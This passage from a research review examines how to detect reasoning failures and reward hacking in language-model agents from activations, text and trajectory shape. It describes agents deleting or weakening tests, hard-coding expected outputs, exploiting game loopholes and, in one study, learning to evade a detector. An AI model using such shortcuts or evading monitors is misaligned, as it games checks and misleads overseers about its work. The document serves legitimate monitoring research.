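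Cui and Ye also used something like a step length, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how much the output probabilities changed from one pass to the next. They counted exploration as over once the divergence stayed at or below 0.01 for three passes. Exploration lasted 54 percent longer with plausible wrong options than with absurd ones. (The abstract gives 54 percent as the reduction with absurd options, but the figure in the text works out to a reduction of 35 percent.) The questions were otherwise the same, so the options caused the difference. When none of the options was correct, entropy stayed high through all 30 passes.

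This method detects changes of answer to within a pass, but a change of answer may or may not involve a change of method. A model can try three methods that all lead to the same answer, and its answer probabilities might never swing. Huginn also writes nothing during these passes, so a labeller has no text from which to identify the method.

### Predicting failure before the first word

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tried to predict which questions a reasoning model would fail. They trained a linear classifier on the activation vector at the last token of the question, taken before the model had written anything. On a mixture of competition maths problems, the classifier separated solved from unsolved questions with 96.7 to 98.9 percent accuracy for four models. When they trained and tested it only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 70 to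 89 percent.

This classifier measures how difficult a question is for the model. It cannot detect giving up, because it is applied before the model has started. Its score is the same for every attempt at a question, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may explain part of the result. They show that the classifier does much better than predictions based on which competition a question came from (63 to 67 percent) or on surface features such as its length and notation (56 to 72 percent). A harder test would compare it with predictions based on other models' success rates on the same questions.

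A second monitor works during the reasoning. It counts confident phrases, such as "no mistake", and uncertain ones, such as "not sure", in each of 50 equal stages of the trace, and predicts failure if uncertain phrases outnumber confident ones often enough. Its accuracy averaged 85 percent across the four models. Some of the uncertain phrases, such as "give up", "I'm stuck" and "guess", could indicate conceding or guessing, but the monitor counts them together with "wait", "hmm" and "might". It can therefore predict failure, but it can't distinguish a model that has given up from one that is still working on a hard problem. The stages are also fractions of the trace's final length, which is unknown until the model stops writing.

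When either monitor predicts failure, the system stops or prevents the full reasoning and has the model outline an approach instead. With the classifier, it makes the model begin by saying that the question is beyond its capability. This can be a sensible way to save tokens, but the method produces concessions rather than detecting them, so anyone who used these traces to study giving up would be studying the monitor's decisions.

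### Writing on after the answer

Continued writing without progress should be the easiest behavior to detect from trajectory geometry, since a trajectory that makes no progress ought to look different from one that does. Jiang and colleagues' random-walk account of failed reasoning also describes this behavior. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*. They took 4,780 maths problems with correct solution traces and had a 27B model delete any text at the end that was unnecessary because the answer already had enough support. They then compared the activation vectors at the ends of sentences in the retained and removed passages.

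Displacement here means the distance from one sentence end to the next. Forward progress is the part of that movement that points towards the last position in the trace:

Gₜ = (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)·(h_T − hₜ₋₁) / ‖h_T − hₜ₋₁‖,

where hₜ is the position after sentence t and h_T is the last one.

| Average per sentence | Retained | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 44.9 | 21.9 |
| Forward progress | 20.5 | 10.8 |
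| Progress efficiency (forward progress divided by displacement) | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Displacement per token | 2.83 | 1.65 |
| Forward progress per token | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| Curvature (1 − cosine of the turning angle) | 1.17 | 1.09 |

In 79 percent of traces, the removed passage had lower average displacement than the retained one. The displacements of individual sentences overlap heavily between the two groups, and many sentences in both hardly move the vector. He, Wu and colleagues warn against using these scores to decide which sentences to delete. Detecting such a passage without being given its starting point would be much harder than comparing two averages.

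The researchers computed progress efficiency for each sentence and then averaged it. This average was also lower in the removed passage in 79 percent of traces, so the removed passages have smaller steps and also head less directly towards the end of the trace. But heading towards the end may not amount to progress. If positions scatter around a fixed point, a step and the line from its start to the end of the trace both begin at the same displaced position, so both tend to lead back towards the centre. This gives an efficiency of about 0.5 in the scatter model, even though there is no overall movement in any direction. Both observed averages are below that, so even the retained passages don't head towards the end more directly than scatter would.

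The steps could be smaller because of their position, since the removed passages always come last. A fair control would use sentences equally far into traces from which the editor removed nothing. The vectors also come from a separate evaluator model that read the finished text, so they describe how the text affects a reader, not what the original model was doing when it wrote it. Every trace in the study reached the right answer, so the removed passages show a model that continued after it had finished, not one that was stuck.

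The researchers also trained a small network to predict where the editor would cut, partly from estimates of uncertainty and forward progress. They evaluated the network by training other models on the shortened traces. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 49.3 percent on three maths tests after training on one set of shortened traces, compared with 41.1 percent with the full traces and 29.0 percent with random cuts of similar length. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the effect ranged from −1.0 to +1.3 points. Like Peng and colleagues' ablation, these results show that the cuts can be useful, but they don't measure how many sentences separate a predicted cut from the editor's.

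### A study that would test shape directly

No published study seems to divide reasoning traces by the shape of their trajectories and score the boundaries against labelled changes of strategy. Related work does only part of this. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) follows a probe's score along the trace but cuts the trace into equal thirds, on the grounds that reasoning passes through planning, deduction and conclusion. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) fits change points, but to a series of correctness scores, one for each reasoning step.

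The missing study could start from the traces that Gjølbye and colleagues have released. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 30 times on each of 500 programming problems, so a researcher could compare many runs on the same problem. Their recordings include only every tenth token, so the researcher should run the texts through the model again and record every token. QwQ-32B could serve as a second model, used only after every setting is final.

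Two people should label the changes of method without seeing the trajectories. They should include changes that have no cue word, because requiring one would unfairly favor a phrase search. They should label corrections and checks separately, and mark the sentence where each new method begins. If two detectors disagree on 15 percent of changes, the study needs about 460 labelled changes for an 80 percent chance of confirming a five-point difference in their detection rates, and more if many changes come from the same problems.

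With natural shifts, it is unclear whether a detector responds to the shift or to the words around it. A second set of traces can separate the two. The researcher cuts a trace at the end of a sentence, adds "Wait, let me think about this again", and samples 20 continuations. The labellers sort these by whether they keep the old method or adopt a new one. Both groups share the same problem, cue and track up to that point, so any difference between them has to come from what the model does next.

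The descriptors could be step length and turning angle, measured at matching places in each sentence, and directness over 5, 10 and 20 sentences, all in standardised coordinates. A change-point method would turn them into marks. It should look for brief disturbances as well as lasting changes. The baselines, scored on the same traces, would be:

- evenly spaced marks, equal in number to the detector's
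- Peng and colleagues' nine phrases, with and without entropy spikes
- a language model fine-tuned to find shifts in the text
- a probe trained on the activation vectors themselves
- the same descriptors from an unrelated model that reads the finished text

The method succeeds if adding shape to the best combination of these baselines finds at least five percentage points more of the labelled shifts, with each mark placed within two sentences of the shift and a rate of one false mark per 100 sentences. The confidence interval for this gain, computed by resampling whole problems, should exclude zero. The gain should also appear for shifts without a cue phrase, and in the second model. If shape beat the phrases and entropy but added nothing to the probe, it could still be useful as a detector that needs few labels, but the claim that shape carries information of its own would have failed.

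To detect giving up, the researcher would compare each attempt that concedes or guesses with one that continues working on the same problem, at the same number of tokens. The problems would be ones that the model solves in some attempts, so that conceding is not just a correct judgement that the task is impossible. For approaches dropped too early, the labels could come from the change points in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, since a lasting fall in correctness right after a switch suggests that the old approach was better. Those labels would be least reliable when correctness declines gradually, because the paper's method wrongly attributes the decline to a single step.

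The detector's input should end before the first sentence in which the model concedes or guesses. A reasonable target is a within-problem AUROC at least 0.05 higher than the text model's, measured 500 tokens before that sentence. If the signal appears only when the model writes that it cannot solve the problem, a keyword search is enough to detect that it has given up.

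## Detecting reward hacking

When a coding agent's program fails a test, the agent can fix the program or delete the test. Deleting the test is reward hacking, because it makes the failure disappear without doing what the task's designers wanted. An agent that can't change the tests may instead write a program that prints the expected answers (hard-coding) or treats the tested inputs as special cases.

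### Attempts and successes

Labels based on whether a hack succeeds miss failed attempts. If an agent deletes one failing test and another still fails, its score doesn't improve, and the attempt would be labeled honest. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models on programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests. From the first training step, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but they kept real checks, which their programs failed. After about 25 steps, the models began replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. Labels based on success would count most of the early tampering as honest.

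*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a detector. Qwen3 8B made 173,561 attempts at competitive programming problems, each with up to three turns of at most 600 tokens and test results between turns. The model could edit the tests in one version of the task and only its program in the other. A judge model classified most of the final files, and hidden tests showed whether each program worked. About 20 percent of the attempts contained a shortcut. When the model could edit the tests, fewer than 5 percent of those shortcuts succeeded, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones.

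In that version, the best activation-based detector trained on successful shortcuts had a within-problem AUROC of 0.65 for recognising attempted ones, compared with 0.98 when trained on attempts. The other six detectors trained on successes scored below 0.35, so they usually ranked shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. A probe trained only to predict whether the tests would pass made the same mistake, so these detectors may have partly learned to predict that too. The gap between training on successes and training on attempts was much smaller where the tests were read-only and most shortcuts succeeded.

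Whether a hack succeeds also depends on the test runner, which acts after the model has finished writing. A track recorded while the model writes can therefore reveal an attempt, but there is little reason to expect it to show whether the attempt will work.

### Scores that recognise a fine-tuned model

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect hacking token by token. They fine-tuned copies of a Llama, a Qwen and a Falcon model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activation vectors of the last four layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. A classifier used these features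 to estimate the probability that a token came from the hacking copy rather than the ordinary one.

Averaged over a response, these probabilities agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgement of whether the answer gamed its instructions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 to 0.96 for the copies trained on any hacking examples. As the models reasoned, the probabilities started high and fell in Llama, while in Qwen they rose towards the end. In Falcon they rose late in the copies trained on few hacking examples and stayed more level in the others. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens.

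The profiles can't show that Llama decides to hack early and Qwen late. The training labels recorded only which copy wrote the text, so every token from the hacking copy counted as hacking, even punctuation. Any difference between the copies, such as tone, could raise the score.

A follow-up study suggests that this is a real problem. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, put the fine-tuned copies in a text-based household game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easier grader. These are their results for three of the Qwen copies:

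| Training data | Average hacking score | Steps with a cheating action |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Half hacking examples | 0.89 | 22.5% |
| Hacking examples only | 0.97 | 1.0% |

The paper's table also gives an overall cheating rate of 45 percent for the mixed copy, but this seems to count each action under two headings. The copy with the highest score cheated far less than the mixed copy, so the score mostly reflects what a copy was trained on.

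Wilhelm and Kao also used the score to predict whether the agent's next action would be a cheat, with an AUROC of 0.77. But they pooled five Qwen copies, and about 137 of the 184 cheating actions came from the mixed one. With those counts, a detector that only identified which copy was running would reach an AUROC of about 0.90. Recognising the copy can therefore inflate the AUROC in the same way as recognising the problem. Within the mixed copy alone, the score reached an AUROC of 0.83 in the best setting, based on 39 cheating actions, so it may still contain some signal about the action itself.

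### HackTrace

HackTrace avoids this problem because all its attempts come from one model and its labels describe what each attempt did. Its main activation detector scores each token by a weighted sum of the token's normalised activation vectors at layers 18 and 24, then averages the eight highest token scores in the final turn. On problems absent from training, the detector achieved a within-problem AUROC of 0.987.

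| Detector | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked whether the files contain a shortcut | 0.785 |
| Word frequencies in the final files | 0.953 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 |
| Activations, eight highest token scores | 0.987 |
| Several activation scores plus the file features | 0.997 |

The file features include how many tests the agent removed and whether the expected outputs appear in its program. They do almost as well as the activations, and the difference is not statistically significant. For Qwen, combining the two works better than using either alone. But when Jiang, Li and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3.1 8B and editable tests, adding activations lowered the score slightly, from 0.995 for the file features alone to 0.987.

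These shortcuts were also unusually easy to detect. The prompts allowed them by telling the model to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY", but the researchers still counted a solution as a shortcut if it went against what the designers wanted. In the read-only test set, 93 percent of the cheating solutions included a comment naming the shortcut. A model that hacks against its instructions might be less open about it. Reassuringly, the detectors still scored 0.96 or more within problems on attempts made without this permission, although the read-only version of that test had only 37 shortcuts.

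#### Detection before the turn ends

The main advantage of activations over file features is that they are available before the files are finished. Jiang, Li and colleagues applied the same detector to the beginning of each final turn.

| Share of the final turn | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.950 | 0.946 |
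| 90% | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.981 | 0.997 |

Jiang, Li and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment doesn't establish detection before reward hacking occurs. The labels describe the final files and don't mark the token at which a shortcut began. A score of 0.873 at the halfway point could therefore mean that the detector predicted shortcuts before they began, or that half of them had already been written. The model might also have tampered with the tests in an earlier turn, since by a tenth of the way through the final turn it had, on average, already written about half of its total output.

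Another concern is that some of the detector's accuracy could come from length. When the tests are editable, ranking final turns by token count, with shorter turns treated as more suspicious, gives a within-problem AUROC of 0.78, partly because in many shortcuts the model empties the test file and writes no solution. The detector does much better than this.

#### New kinds of shortcut

A detector in use will meet shortcuts that were not in its training data. Jiang, Li and colleagues removed one kind of shortcut at a time from the training examples. Hard-coding and special cases were still easy to detect when left out, with scores of 0.992 and 0.999. The score for tampering with the tests fell from 0.968 to 0.764.

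The detector scored lower still, 0.634, on a different set of programming tasks with solutions written by another Qwen model. A version that combined the token scores with learned weights, instead of averaging the highest eight, scored 0.917 on those tasks. But it transferred worse from test tampering to shortcuts in the program itself, scoring 0.671 compared with 0.959 for the averaging version. Someone choosing between the two could not have known in advance which would better detect a new kind of hack.

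### Activations before a shortcut

Detecting something that leads to reward hacking, such as repeated failure, might give warning before the model hacks. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives an example. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and found a direction in activation space for each emotion, including "desperate".

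They then measured activation along that direction during a programming task with an impossible time limit. It was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once a shortcut that worked only for the test data had passed. Across similar tasks, pushing the activations towards "desperate" increased reward hacking, and pushing them towards "calm" reduced it.

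The steering results show that this is more than a correlation. When the researchers steered the activations away from "calm", the model cheated amid outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical, so reading the text may not be enough to detect reward hacking.

The natural level of this direction may not make a good detector, because a model that fails five times and then honestly reports that the task is impossible might show the same rise. Testing this would require comparing attempts that have failed equally often, some of which go on to cheat. Anthropic suggests using such directions as an early warning but reports no false alarm rate for hacking in this account.

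### Why none of this tests shape

All three projects measure a track's location in activation space or how far it extends in a chosen direction, not its shape. HackTrace's main detector ignores even the order of the positions, because shuffling the tokens' vectors doesn't change the eight highest token scores. Wu and Tang's "shortcut" direction, which they derived from ordinary sentences unrelated to programming, separated hacking from other attempts with an AUROC of 0.97.

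The measure closest to trajectory shape is the slope of Wilhelm and colleagues' score over the last fifth of the reasoning. But trajectories with different shapes can produce the same scores. Suppose the score is a position's first coordinate. A trajectory through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) is straight, while one through (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) makes a right-angled turn at each of its two inner points. Both produce the scores 0, 1, 2, 3. The slope also hasn't proved to be a dependable warning. Wilhelm and Kao included it among their predictors and found no general tendency for the score to rise before risky actions.

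Some evidence suggests that hacking lasts long enough to count as a mode. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with a loophole that revealed the solution. The models often played several games before they first used the loophole, and almost always used it again afterwards. A track with one point per game might show a lasting change at that first use. But the models also kept a memory of earlier games, so a search of the transcript for the first use of the loophole might find the same change.

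### How much the text reveals

Detectors that read only text are a strong baseline for any method based on activations. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter network on the text of records of agents doing command-line tasks. The network turns each record into 128 numbers, and a linear probe on those numbers detected hacks with an AUROC of 0.947. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of the runs without hacks, it caught 83 percent of the hacks. The detector needed no access to the agents' activations and could run on a laptop.

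The 0.947 can't be compared directly with HackTrace's 0.987, because the agents and tasks differ and Belenky and colleagues pooled their tasks. The 0.947 may also be too high. Before the study, a language model rewrote the agents' messages in the hacking runs to remove open references to hacking, while the honest runs kept their original wording. The probe could have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. Its score fell to 0.621 without the agents' reasoning, and a network trained from scratch without that text reached 0.763. Both results fit this explanation, but they would also occur if the reasoning itself revealed the hacks. Running the honest messages through the same rewriter would help distinguish these explanations.

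Agents often write about their shortcuts. *BaitBench* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, examined 681 runs that two judges had labelled as hacking. In 59 percent, the agent wrote that it had found the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Activations could add the most information in the other 41 percent, but it is hard to say whether those agents were hiding the shortcut or had failed to recognise it as one.

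### How many alarms are right

AUROC doesn't depend on how common hacking is, but the share of alarms that are correct does. In HackTrace, only 0.9 percent of 4,000 attempts contained a shortcut when the tests were read-only and the prompt did not invite one. On the main test set, the combined detector caught 99 percent of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest attempts. At these rates, among 10,000 attempts, it would flag 89 of the 90 that contain a shortcut and 99 of the 9,910 honest ones. Only 89 of the 188 alarms, or about 47 percent, would be correct.

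This is an illustration, because the 0.9 percent and the error rates come from different sets of attempts. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested the activation detector on the attempts with the neutral prompt, using the threshold that gave 1 percent false positives on the main test set. It caught 73 percent of the 37 shortcuts and flagged about 0.1 percent of the honest attempts, or roughly 27 correct alarms and 4 false ones. A larger share of the alarms was correct than in the illustration, but the detector missed about a quarter of the shortcuts.

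The same threshold did much worse when the agent could edit the tests and the prompt no longer said "by any means necessary". The detector flagged 3 percent of honest attempts and caught 82 percent of shortcuts. Shortcuts made up 19.5 percent of attempts in that setting, so most flagged attempts were still shortcuts. If shortcuts had made up only 0.9 percent, about one in five flagged attempts would have been a shortcut. Hacking can also be far more common. In *BaitBench*, GPT-5.4 hacked in 51 percent of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 71 percent, each using its own company's agent software. At such rates, nearly every run flagged by the illustrative detector would be a hack.

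Checking an agent repeatedly produces more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of honest actions, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 39 percent of honest runs of 50 actions. Applying a change-point rule such as CUSUM to the probe's score could reduce false alarms but would delay detection. Training a model against a detector can also change the behaviour the detector is meant to catch, as Jiang, Li and colleagues found when a model learned to evade a detector based on word frequencies.

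### Adding shape to HackTrace's score

Trajectory shape would be fairly easy to test directly on HackTrace's data. The attempts, labels and split into training and test problems are public, and running the texts through Qwen3 8B again would recover the activations for every token. One could then check whether step length, turning angle and directness improve the activation score in comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

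Adding them to the score for complete turns would be the obvious version, but it leaves almost no room for improvement. The activation score already reaches 0.987, and Jiang, Li and colleagues estimate that errors in the labels could account for differences of 0.002 to 0.006 between detectors. Two harder cases are more promising:

- **Unfinished turns.** The researcher would score each attempt after a fixed number of tokens, such as 100 or 200, so that the turn's final length can't leak into the result.
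- **A kind of shortcut absent from training.** When the training examples contain no test tampering, the activation score falls to 0.764. Step lengths and angles don't depend on a direction learned from other kinds of shortcut, so they might transfer better.

For each case, the researcher would fit two classifiers on the training problems only. The first would use the activation score, the number of tokens so far and simple features of the text so far. The second would use the same inputs plus the shape descriptors, computed over windows of, say, 25 and 50 tokens in standardised coordinates. The test would count as passed if adding the shape descriptors raised the within-problem AUROC by at least 0.02 and the interval for the gain, computed by resampling whole problems, excluded zero. The gain should also appear in Llama 3.1 8B.

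A difference in file format could be mistaken for reward hacking. An agent that tampers with the tests has to write a test file, and a test file probably has a different trajectory from a program whether or not the agent is cheating. In some honest attempts, the agent also rewrites the test file but doesn't weaken it, so the researcher should compare those attempts with the ones where it does. If trajectory shape separates programs from test files but not weakened tests from intact ones, the difference reflects file type, not reward hacking.

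Measuring advance warning requires one more label, the token at which the shortcut begins. For hard-coding, this could be the start of the first line that contains an expected output. For tampering, it could be the point where the agent first changes or leaves out a test. The researcher would then use only the tokens before the shortcut. Each attempt would be compared with honest attempts at the same problem that had reached the same kind of file after a similar number of tokens. The researcher would report how many tokens before the shortcut the alarm comes, using a threshold that flags at most 1 percent of honest attempts.
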